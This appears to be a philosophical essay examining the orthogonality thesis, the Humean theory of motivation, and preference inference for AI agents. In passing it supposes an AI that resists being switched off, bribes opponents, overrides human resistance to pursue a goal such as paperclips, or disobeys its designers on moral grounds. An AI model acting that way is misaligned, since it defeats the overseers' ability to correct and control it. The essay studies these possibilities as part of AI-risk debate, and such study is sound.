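Perhaps Vera is a skilled player who wants to lose. She picks the move with the higher score in the bottom row, so she leaves the queen. Or perhaps she wants to win but plays so badly that she always picks the worst move available. She then picks the move with the lower score in the top row, which also means leaving the queen. Watching more games won't show which description is right, because both predict the same move every time.

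Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what she might do in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour π if p(R) = π. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative:

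(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Whenever one pair of planner and reward function fits a person's behaviour, another pair with exactly the opposite values fits equally well. In fact, every reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner. For example, Vera might care only about collecting stamps but have a planner that makes her play chess regardless.

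Most bad players wouldn't lose as reliably as Vera. A beginner who moved at random would sometimes save her queen, so after enough games we could tell the beginner apart from a skilled player who was trying to lose. To lose as reliably as the skilled player, Vera has to find the worst move every time, which is as difficult as finding the best one. It would be very odd to describe her as trying to win. But this is a judgement about how planners and values usually go together, which we can't infer from a record of her moves.

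### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so a person's real values and their exact opposites are about equally simple by this measure.

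Some of the simplest pairs are useless. In one, Vera values nothing and merely behaves as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and values making exactly the moves she makes. A sensible description, in which she wants to win but overlooks pawns when she is tired, has to describe her mistakes. Describing real human biases takes a lot of detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

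The result about opposite values holds for any programming language in which reversing a pair is a short operation. The claim that sensible descriptions are more complex than the useless ones is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

In physics this sort of ambiguity would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, compares it to having two theories of gravity that make all the same predictions, so that we could use either one equally well. We could also use either description of Vera to predict her next move, but a friend who wants to help her needs to know whether to offer her lessons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any reward function might be the right one, then whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which the loss is at least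 half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because "Vera wants to win" is a claim about Vera's psychology and can be true even if she ought to let her young opponent beat her. But solving either problem requires an extra premise. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions", which cover what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since we constantly judge what others want and often agree.

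Philosophers' definitions of desire can supply an assumption, but a crude one. If desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about, then the Vera who always finds the worst move wants to lose. This definition treats every regular failure as a success, as in the case of the woman who tends to stutter. On Sinhababu's richer account, desires also affect pleasure and attention, so we could ask whether Vera is disappointed when she loses. We would still need to assume that a sigh and a long face are signs of disappointment.

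### What stronger assumptions can do

In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with a known pattern of random error. Under this assumption, an observer who sees the same person act in sufficiently different environments can work out her reward function completely, except for an added constant that doesn't affect her choices.

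This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the assumption about errors rules out Vera's perfectly hopeless planner. That assumption also has to be accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a mildly mistaken assumption about how people choose can lead to very large errors about what they value. People do make systematic mistakes. For example, if someone always stays up too late and regrets it, an observer who treats all errors as random will conclude that she likes being tired.

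One alternative is to learn the planner as well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt in which a flexible model starts out close to rational, with some random error, and then adapts to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. They call it promising, but it still begins by assuming that people are more or less trying to get what they value.

### An agent that is unsure what to value

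Designers could also build a machine that treats its own values as something to find out. The computer scientist Daniel Dewey described agents of this kind in 2011, and Bostrom gives a version of the formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The agent chooses the act a that maximises:

Σ_w P(w | E, a) × Σ_U P(V(U) | w) × U(w)

Here E is the agent's evidence so far, and w is a possible world. Each U is a candidate value function, which gives every world a score. V(U) is the proposition that U meets a criterion the designers chose, such as "U is what Ada values". The sum over U is the average score of a world, weighted by how likely each candidate is to meet the criterion. The sum over w then averages these scores over all the worlds the act might lead to.

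Suppose a robot clearing out Ada's attic finds a box of old letters. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she treasures them and an 80 per cent chance that she would rather have the space. Throwing them out scores −100 if she treasures them and 10 if she doesn't, while leaving them scores 0 either way. The expected score of throwing them out is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12, so leaving them is better. But the robot could also ask Ada and then do what she prefers, losing 1 point for disturbing her. The expected score of asking is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is the highest of the three, so the robot asks.

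Ada says she doesn't want the letters, and the robot throws them out. It acts as soon as it learns what Ada values, but that belief doesn't motivate it without its criterion. A second robot could have all the same beliefs and the opposite criterion, "U is the reverse of what Ada values". For this robot, throwing out the letters scores 100 if she treasures them and −10 if she doesn't. Asking is again the best option, with an expected score of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 − 1 = 19. When Ada gives the same answer, the second robot leaves the letters where they are.

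The robots' beliefs about Ada guide what they do only because each robot has a criterion that makes those beliefs relevant. A sand-counter could learn the same facts about Ada and ignore the box. The robots also need an assumption about how Ada's words relate to her values, which enters the formula through P(V(U) | w). A robot that was certain Ada always said the opposite of what she wanted would keep the letters, and listening to her for longer wouldn't correct that belief.

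An anti-Humean might say that the criterion isn't a desire, and compare it to a rule of inference, as Nagel did with concern for the future. But the criterion behaves as we would expect a final goal to behave, since the designers can change it without affecting the robot's ability to predict and plan, and the robot will then pursue something else.

The designers could even choose the criterion "U ranks worlds by how good they really are". Any new belief about what is good could then change the agent's plans, much as the motivating-belief objection predicts. A Humean would attribute these changes to the agent's standing desire to do what is right. But the formula describes only one way to build an agent, and it doesn't rule out a mind whose criterion would itself change when it came to believe that something is good.

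## Does defining intelligence as means-end skill assume Hume's view?

Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, but not the choice of final goals. Some critics think this makes the orthogonality thesis true by definition. If intelligence produces only beliefs and plans, then more of it won't produce new goals. But that premise is Hume's view of reason, which an anti-Humean wouldn't grant, so Bostrom would be assuming what he set out to prove.

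### A definition and a claim

The charge would be fair if Bostrom had defined intelligence as whatever produces beliefs and plans but *cannot* produce goals. Anti-Humeans think that the ability to work out what is true sometimes produces goals too, and this definition would exclude that ability.

His actual definition picks out a skill and leaves open what else an agent needs in order to have it. If we define a sprinter's speed as how quickly she runs 100 metres, we haven't mentioned her heart, but it doesn't follow that a fast sprinter could have any kind of heart. Similarly, a very good planner might need to be able to assess final goals, even though the definition of planning skill doesn't mention this ability.

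Even the question-begging definition wouldn't prove the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a woman craves a drug, and a surgeon alters her brain so that she plans far better. Even if planning skill itself never creates or removes a craving, the changes that improved her planning might also have removed hers.

Bostrom's definition is "thin" in the sense that an agent can satisfy it without meeting any standard for what it ought to want. The orthogonality thesis adds the substantive claim that more or less any level of this skill can be combined with more or less any final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* overstates this claim when it says the thesis assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it could be true even if intelligence and values were closely connected in every animal on Earth.

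People can also accept the thin definition and deny the claim. To the objection that the thesis is too obvious to need defending, Armstrong replies that the opposite view is surprisingly common. One of his examples is based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If all agents had to behave as Gewirth's principle requires, no planner, however skilled, could have the final goal of enslaving everyone.

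### Why Bostrom chose the thin sense

Bostrom uses the thin sense of "intelligence" because he wants to predict what different systems would do. Similarly, a bank worried about a burglar needs to know whether he can open the safe, and can ignore whether burglary is reasonable. Bostrom grants that it can matter whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable, but he thinks a system could fail those tests and still be very powerful. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, also takes him to mean efficiency and skill at means-end reasoning rather than any value-laden form of rationality.

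This is also why Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence and not rationality. Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he can plan superbly. Similarly, Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. This would be possible if an agent could plan impeccably while lacking some other faculty that full understanding requires.

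Bostrom's definition doesn't guarantee that any agent could meet that condition. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of his graph of intelligence and goals. They would do so only if every brilliant planner must have the faculty for understanding them. In that case, no agent at the top of the intelligence axis would have goals that conflict with morality.

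Armstrong thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better word. He points out that "all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, while "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

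Calling an AI an "efficient algorithm" removes the suggestion that an intelligent agent must be wise or good, but it also makes us think of narrow systems like chess computers. Armstrong's thesis covers much more than those. By his definition, a superhuman AI would write the most successful novels and motivate employees better than anyone. It is less obvious that something with such a deep understanding of people could be indifferent to them, and the new wording doesn't settle whether it could.

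### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis when "intelligence" has its thin meaning. They object to its role in the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
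3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think premise 1 is true only of general intelligence, the kind people have, and premise 2 only of instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a given goal. If they are right, the argument equivocates on "intelligence", like the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore no feathers are dark.

One way to repair the argument is to use the instrumental sense throughout. But the program AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, endangers nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to look beyond the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem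 is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous program would have to resemble the general. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that such a program could realise that bribing its opponent would help, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

The other way is to use the general sense of "intelligence" throughout. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count sand could decide that it was a waste of time. Müller and Cannon expect that a superintelligence with all our abilities could do the same. They consider a reply based on Hume's view, that the agent might see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to change it. But they treat this as an extra premise that needs its own defence.

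The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a fairly clear rationale. The thought "I can't win if I am turned off" helps a Go player win, while the thought "some things are more important than Go" doesn't. Even the general in the example gives up the battle to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. A person brought up to count sand would want other things too, such as company and comfort, and might give up counting to get them. Müller and Cannon observe that we often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. An agent with a single final goal would have no such conflict.

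An AI also need not have the same mix of abilities as a human. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and that general intelligence isn't a single capacity. If so, a machine could be much better than people at planning and much worse at judging what is worth doing. These arguments show that a superintelligence might have no use for questioning its goal, not that it would never do so.

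### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because by definition it far exceeds humans in virtually every domain. But he thinks it would rarely or never change them as a result.

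He gives the same reason as Dung. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge any new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, so it would usually keep the goal it had.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to smash the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it found unless the paperclip-maker adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, think that cases that depend on an agent's surroundings refute only a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal in every environment. A weaker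 version requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. The weaker version seems to be enough for Bostrom, because his claim is about what is possible in principle.

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the complaint that some thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible to the Go player. The Go player may be able to consider a thought without being able to conclude that it is true. Any intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from concluding that the moon is. He says the Go player might reject "keeping a promise is better than not keeping it" for the same reason, since by "better" it means "leads to more wins at Go".

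This is too quick, because the Go player could presumably also learn what *people* mean by "better". Häggström recognises the problem and returns to the argument from moral realism and judgement internalism that Dung discusses. He doubts its premises, but he accepts that if they were true, they would defeat most of his reasoning, and we could expect the paperclip-maker to give up its goal.

Häggström now admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in one of his own arguments. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This answer assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal that no moral discovery would change, and his opponents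 deny that a sufficiently intelligent agent can.

The Humean assumption in this debate is that an agent can judge a new goal only by how well adopting it would serve the goals it already has. Bostrom's definition of intelligence as means-end skill neither includes nor supports this assumption. An agent could be an outstanding planner and still occasionally adopt a new final goal simply because it judged that goal to be good.

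Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures all possible final goals as points in a space, with an agent's goal moving through the space as it reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, most points are places where a superintelligence's goal could settle. If every superintelligence must discover and obey the moral truth, there may be only one such point. The number could also be somewhere in between. The thin definition of intelligence is consistent with all of these possibilities, so it doesn't make the thesis trivial.

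### Predicting people who reflect on their goals

A skilled planner has to predict what other agents will do, including agents who reflect on their goals. Müller and Cannon note that superhuman instrumental skill would seem to require an understanding of "agents, intentions, and ethical reflections on goals", though they grant for the sake of argument that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. Their concern gives anti-Humeans a better argument than any objection to the definition of intelligence.

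Suppose the sand-counter needs a mayor to close the beach for a month. The mayor wants to protect both the hotel workers, who would lose their wages, and the nesting turtles, which would benefit from the quiet. She has never had to choose between them, so her past decisions don't reveal what she will do. The sand-counter has to work out what she will think once she has thought it through properly. To do that, it must recognize which arguments are good and notice when a reason she gives in one case applies equally to another. The mayor uses these same abilities to decide what is worth caring about.

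Prediction and the assessment of ends might therefore rely on some of the same mechanisms. *A Rejection of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that the ability to question one's goals may be a prerequisite for general cognition. Railton makes a similar but more developed suggestion, that responding to evidence and responding to ethical features have a common root.

But an agent can use the same machinery for someone else's goals without adopting them. A chess program can look for its opponent's best reply with the procedure it uses to find its own moves, after reversing the scores. It can become very good at finding moves that would beat it while still playing to win. The sand-counter could likewise work through the mayor's decision using her values in place of its own, then use the result to choose what to tell her.

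An anti-Humean can answer that thinking about ends is more like arithmetic than chess. If you work out what a careful accountant will get when she adds a column of figures, you will normally believe the answer yourself. Similarly, if there are truths about what is worth wanting and the mayor is good at finding them, the sand-counter will reach the same conclusion as her if it predicts that conclusion by reasoning as she does. It might instead rely on statistics about how mayors behave, but these would be less useful for predicting someone with a new and better argument.

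Armstrong argues that planning skill could still serve any goal. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. If one could exist, we could connect it to a less intelligent agent that wants only to count sand. The agent would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one for the count. The Oracle would do all the reasoning about the mayor, and the two together would be a superintelligent sand-counter. Armstrong finds it hard to believe that an agent with certain goals would be able to plan but would lose that ability if its goals changed.

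An opponent could reply that the Oracle, after thinking through the mayor's reasons, would start to care about the hotel workers and refuse to answer. Reasoning as the mayor does might lead the Oracle to believe that the workers' wages matter more than the count, but that belief would also have to motivate the Oracle to refuse. A Humean will say that it can't do so without a desire the Oracle already had.

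## Can orthogonality be true if the Humean theory is false?

The orthogonality thesis isn't refuted just because the Humean theory is false and a belief about what is good can motivate an agent without help from any desire. The motivating-belief objection succeeds only if intelligent agents also acquire such beliefs and the resulting motivation prevails. Bostrom offers three replies that don't rely on the Humean theory. A strong enough desire could outweigh the beliefs, an intelligent agent might never acquire them, or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

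### How widely do philosophers accept Hume's view?

It would be risky to rest the orthogonality thesis on the Humean theory, because philosophers disagree about most of the surrounding issues. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

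| Topic | Answers | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reason | Aristotelian 39%, Humean 31%, Kantian 19% | 888 |
| Moral judgement | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21% | 1,636 |
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62%, moral anti-realism 26% | 1,719 |
| Moral motivation | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% | 1,429 |

Some philosophers endorsed more than one answer. If we count those who chose only "Humean", the figure falls from 31 to 28 per cent.

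The question about practical reason comes closest to the Humean theory of motivation, but it isn't the same question. A philosopher might call herself a Kantian because she thinks reason makes demands on everyone, and still think that nobody meets those demands without a desire to. So the Humean theory could be the most popular view of motivation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, even though fewer than a third of these philosophers are Humeans about practical reason.

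The totals also don't show how many philosophers accept both moral realism and judgement internalism. That combination threatens orthogonality, because arguments that a superintelligence would have to be moral usually need both. The totals of 62 and 41 per cent add up to 103, so if the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be anywhere from 3 to 41 per cent. Either way, enough philosophers reject Hume's view that it is worth asking whether the orthogonality thesis could be true without it.

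### A desire strong enough to win

The sand-counter might learn that suffering is bad, and this belief alone might give it some motivation to relieve suffering. Bostrom points out that it could still go on counting if it had a standing desire to count of "sufficient, overriding strength". For example, if the belief motivates it with a strength of 5 and the desire with a strength of 50, it will keep counting.

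An opponent might answer that the belief will motivate the agent more strongly as the agent learns more. If every suffering creature adds another 5, the sand-counter will leave the beach when it hears about the eleventh. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible agent at each level of intelligence has the goal. However strongly the belief motivates, we can describe another agent whose desire to count is stronger. To rule out all of these agents, the opponent needs a kind of moral motivation that no desire could outweigh.

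McDowell thought that one consideration can silence others, leaving them with no weight at all. If the sight of suffering silenced every competing consideration, strengthening the sand-counter's desire would have no effect. But McDowell made this claim only about virtuous people, and he didn't think cleverness makes people virtuous.

Hardly anyone makes this claim about all agents, since philosophers today reject the idea that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account must allow for people who grasp a moral fact but aren't moved enough to act on it. Some are temporarily irrational or weak-willed, but others have "a more indelible motivational makeup" that gets in the way. The sand-counter nearly fits this second description.

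The philosopher John Danaher is less sure that this reply works. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 9*, he predicts that a staunch moral realist will say that true moral beliefs are likely to overwhelm an agent's other motives. A realist can say this, but realism doesn't require it, because there could be objective facts about what is good even if they did little to motivate people.

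Opponents of orthogonality have a better argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, anti-Humeans trace failures of moral motivation to failures of cognition. People who know what they ought to do may not be moved to do it because they are exhausted, distracted or depressed. A superintelligence might never be any of these, and if so, its moral beliefs might motivate it much more reliably than ours motivate us.

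This would remove some of the ordinary obstacles to acting well, but not competing desires. A well-rested and clear-headed mother may still spend money on her daughter's piano lessons even though she believes the money would do more good elsewhere. And if by a cognitive failure anti-Humeans mean a failure to appreciate how important something is, an agent could have this defect and still predict and plan extremely well.

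### What the reply gives away

Even if the desire to count sand is always stronger, the sand-counter now has some motivation to relieve suffering for its own sake, so relieving suffering is one of its final goals. If every sufficiently intelligent agent must acquire this motivation, no such agent can want *only* to count sand.

Suppose the sand-counter can buy either of two sorting machines. They cost the same and work equally fast, but one would poison a village's water. An agent that cared only about the count would have no preference, except perhaps to avoid trouble with the villagers. An agent that also had a faint concern about suffering would choose the clean machine. But if the poisonous machine were much faster, even the agent with that faint concern would buy it.

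Bostrom's wording obscures this difference. He replies that a strong desire could motivate an intelligent agent to pursue any *course of action*, but the orthogonality thesis is about any *final goal*. An agent can usually act as a pure sand-counter would without having exactly the same goals. One could treat the missing agents as exceptions allowed by "more or less", but they are a much larger group than the exceptions Bostrom lists, so it is more accurate to say that the thesis becomes narrower. A highly intelligent agent could still care about sand far more than about anything else, and for most practical purposes this would be just as bad.

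### Is this Humeanism in all but name?

A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 9* thought Bostrom was drawing a needlessly fine distinction. The reader argued that we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives, so if a desire could overwhelm a motivating belief, that belief motivates only weakly. The Humean theory would then be false, but too close to true for the difference to matter. The reader accepted the theory and saw no reason for Bostrom to avoid relying on it.

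The commenter is right that strength is relative, but the relative strength of beliefs and desires can differ between agents. Perhaps Roberta's belief that the textile workers were suffering unjustly was enough on its own to move her, and would have moved her to give up her degree. The Humean theory would then be badly wrong about Roberta, but Bostrom's reply would be unaffected, because it needs only a possible agent with some desire stronger than any such belief.

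The same commenter suggested restating the Humean theory without the words "belief" and "desire", as the claim that the thoughts that predict events are separate from the thoughts that motivate. A moral judgement that motivated an agent but played no part in predicting anything would then be compatible with the theory. But this gives anti-Humeans most of what they want. They claim that people can discover that something is good and be moved by the discovery, and they don't need to claim that it also helps people predict events.

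### Can a trained system have fixed desires?

Another objection is that engineers train AI systems rather than writing desires into them, so a system ends up with whatever motives the training happens to produce. Perhaps, then, we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence would have a fixed desire that could withstand everything it learned. Evolution gave people strong instincts, but people have sometimes overcome them by reasoning. A machine that started out wanting paperclips might likewise find out what pleasure is like and conclude that it was more worth having.

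The point about training is correct, but it shows only that designers may be unable to choose a system's desires, not that the system will lack strong ones. Parents can't make their son love football, but he may come to love it anyway. Even if every current method produced machines with weak and changeable desires, that wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible in principle.

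The comparison with human instincts deserves more attention. Dung suggests that an AI's final goal might resemble our basic drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise however much they reflect. Hunger strikers are a partial counterexample. They remain hungry, but some of them act on what they believe to be right until they die. Nobody can do the same by refusing to breathe, because a person who holds her breath for long enough faints and starts breathing again. (By then breathing is a reflex and not something she does for a reason, so it isn't a perfect model of a final goal either.)

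Hunger strikes suggest that moral conviction can override even a very strong human desire. A Humean will say that the striker has an even stronger desire for justice, while an anti-Humean will say that her belief was enough. Most people who believe in a cause still eat when they are hungry, and neither explanation implies that every possible agent with the striker's conviction would refuse food.

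### Never acquiring the belief

Bostrom's simpler reply is that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring any of them.

Danaher, quoted in *Superintelligence 9*, uses an analogy to defend this reply against the objection that we would expect a more intelligent agent to know more. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and that false beliefs might do this as well as true ones. Similarly, intelligence in Bostrom's sense is about getting what one wants, and an agent might not need true beliefs to get it. Danaher notes that many philosophers reject Plantinga's argument, and that human designers would presumably try to build machines that form true beliefs. But he thinks Bostrom's claim is hard to defeat, because it requires only that an agent could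 be intelligent without having true beliefs about every subject.

The reply doesn't need Plantinga. An agent can be very well informed about whatever affects its goal without being well informed about everything else. An excellent ship's navigator, for example, may know nothing about opera. Similarly, a sand-counter with false beliefs about tides will lose count, so it has good reason to get the tides right, but it may still count accurately if it has false beliefs about the badness of suffering, or none at all.

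Opponents of the orthogonality thesis often compare moral truths with mathematical ones. People can see that there are infinitely many primes without wanting to learn it, and we would be astonished if a superintelligence couldn't do calculus. If moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, it would be odd for the same agent to miss them. But a planner has a use for calculus, because the machines it builds will break if its calculations are wrong. It isn't obvious that moral mistakes would interfere with its plans in the same way.

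The opponent can also say that general reasoning will lead to moral truths whether or not the agent has a use for them. Making the agent's values more coherent wouldn't be enough, since even Caligula's could be perfectly coherent. Reasoning would have to reveal moral truths to an agent that began with none. Some realists believe it can, but this is a claim about moral knowledge and doesn't follow from the view that beliefs can motivate.

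Moral anti-realists can reach Bostrom's conclusion more directly. If nothing is objectively good, no amount of intelligence will lead an agent to *know* that something is, though the agent might mistakenly believe it.

### Does predicting people require moral knowledge?

An opponent could argue that moral beliefs are useful to a planner after all, because other agents have them. The argument would go like this:

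1. There are moral truths, and whoever understands them is moved to act on them.
2. These truths influence what people do, so nobody can predict people accurately without understanding them.
3. An agent whose plans affect people has to predict what they will do.
4. So a highly intelligent agent whose plans affect people will be moved to act morally.

If this is right, the orthogonality thesis could still be true of agents that have nothing to do with us. An agent that wanted to calculate the digits of pi on an uninhabited planet wouldn't have to predict anybody. Neither would an agent whose project was too small for people to notice, or one so powerful that nothing people did made a difference. But the goals that worry people most, such as turning the Earth into paperclips, would mostly be impossible for an agent to have if it was clever enough to achieve them and still had to deal with human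 resistance.

The weak point is step 2. People's actions depend on what they *believe* is right, and those beliefs may be false. PhilPapers asked philosophers whether it is permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances. About 48 per cent thought it is, 26 per cent accepted only vegetarianism, and 18 per cent accepted only veganism. A caterer who wants to predict what they will order at a conference has to understand all three groups, and at most one group can be right. She can predict what the mistaken philosophers will order without sharing their opinion, so it is hard to see why she would have to share the opinion of the ones who are right.

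A predictor sometimes has to work out which argument is better, as the sand-counter did to predict the mayor's decision. But an argument can be better by the mayor's standards, given what she already values, without convincing an agent with other values.

The step from prediction to understanding is also too quick. A system could predict people very well from patterns in their behaviour, and an anti-Humean could say that such a system knows the moral truths implicitly. But anti-Humeans usually claim that moral beliefs motivate because of what it is like to recognise that something matters, or because of the role that such beliefs play in deliberation. It would be a further and less plausible claim that information stored in a statistical model is enough to motivate.

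The argument still has some value, because being good at predicting people probably does bring a great deal of knowledge about human morality. But this isn't the kind of knowledge anti-Humeans have had in mind.

### Discovering objective values

Some recent writers expect advanced AI systems to adopt objective values if there are any. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers several ways artificial agents might come to share values with humans. In one, moral realism is true and machines discover the moral truth for themselves. She compares this to mathematics, where a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial can all prove the same theorem.

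She claims only that there is "a decent chance" of such an agreement, because what the objective values are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions. This claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows that most intelligent agents might be good.

Sekatskaya also distinguishes recognising an obligation from being compelled to fulfil it. Free agents can break moral laws, unlike laws of physics, which is why we can blame them when they do. She then concludes that, if there are objective moral truths and AI systems are agents, their values will differ from ours only where ours fail to match the objective ones. This is hard to reconcile with her account of freedom, because an artificial agent that is free to do wrong may know exactly what is right and choose something else, as people do. Her conclusion seems to need the premise that moral motivation prevails, and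 her account of freedom counts against it.

Her argument also implies that if an AI discovered that its designers had the wrong values, it would have a duty to disobey them. This is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that moral discovery would make machines obedient.

### Knowing the right answer and making a moral judgement

*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström 2019) examines moral realism as one of several possible problems for Bostrom's view. Dung credits Häggström with the argument from moral realism, judgement internalism and knowable moral truths. Häggström considers the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thinks they call for some humility in predicting what a superintelligence would want.

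Dung replies that judgement internalism is a claim about when something counts as a moral judgement, not about what moral judgements cause. Similarly, a woman counts as a widow only if her spouse has died, but calling her a widow doesn't cause the death. A strict internalist can deny that a machine with no motivation to avoid killing has judged killing to be wrong, but denying this won't prevent the machine from killing.

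So the argument uses "moral judgement" in two ways. A superintelligence could plausibly say what is right and explain why, but internalism doesn't guarantee that this would motivate it to do what is right. If a moral judgement must include motivation, intelligence alone might never lead to one.

This is a good answer to an argument based on internalism, but it doesn't refute an anti-Humean who makes a stronger claim. She might say that nobody can fully understand *why* killing is wrong without being moved, because of what that understanding consists in and not because of how we use a word. An agent without the motivation would then be missing some knowledge as well. It might give the standard explanations correctly but go wrong in unfamiliar cases, like a student who has memorised a proof and can't adapt it.

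If she is right, we should expect unmotivated agents to make more moral mistakes. This is more interesting than a definition because it is a claim about what such agents can do. But the orthogonality thesis could still be true. An agent that was slightly worse at hard moral questions, and knew it, could ask someone better whenever it needed to predict the answer. To conclude that an agent without moral understanding must be less intelligent, the anti-Humean has to show that no agent could plan well without that understanding.

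### Minds without beliefs or desires

Bostrom's last reply is that someone might build a highly intelligent system with no clear equivalent of human beliefs and desires. A theory about what beliefs can do wouldn't apply to a mind without them. Danaher finds such a system hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as an equivalent, but he grants that it may be possible.

An ant colony suggests how a system like this might have final goals. Colonies often find a short route to food, although no ant compares the routes. Ants leave a scent trail as they walk, and the scent builds up faster on a shorter route, so more ants follow it. If someone blocks the route, the colony will find another, and if the food runs out, the ants will stop coming. We might therefore say that getting food is the colony's goal and that using a particular route is only a means, even if we find no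 belief or desire about the food in any one ant.

An alien mind could certainly have final goals in Dung's undemanding sense of "goal", but it is then hard to deny that it also has desires. If a desire is whatever disposes an agent to bring something about, then the colony, or something in it, has one. Smith's argument that having a goal consists in having a desire would apply to the colony too.

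It would be just as hard for a superintelligence to lack beliefs. Intelligence, as Bostrom defines it, includes skill at prediction, so it would constantly have to predict things like whether it will rain on Thursday. If it predicted rain and the day was dry, something in it would have represented the world wrongly, and that is enough for a belief in the broad sense. So a system that literally had no beliefs or desires would probably not be very intelligent.

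Bostrom's claim is more cautious than this, since he says only that there might be no *clear* equivalents of the human states. An alien mind might have predictions and dispositions organised so differently from ours that we couldn't clearly separate its beliefs from its desires. An anti-Humean theory based on how people deliberate might then not apply to such a mind.

But if an alien mind can have final goals without human-like desires, it might equally have moral intentions without human-like beliefs. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a test for whether a machine has its own ethics rather than rules its designers imposed. The machine must be able to derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu defines these abilities by what they do, without requiring human-like beliefs, desires or feelings. An alien mind might even form states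 that work like motivating beliefs, making it act morally as soon as it understood certain facts.

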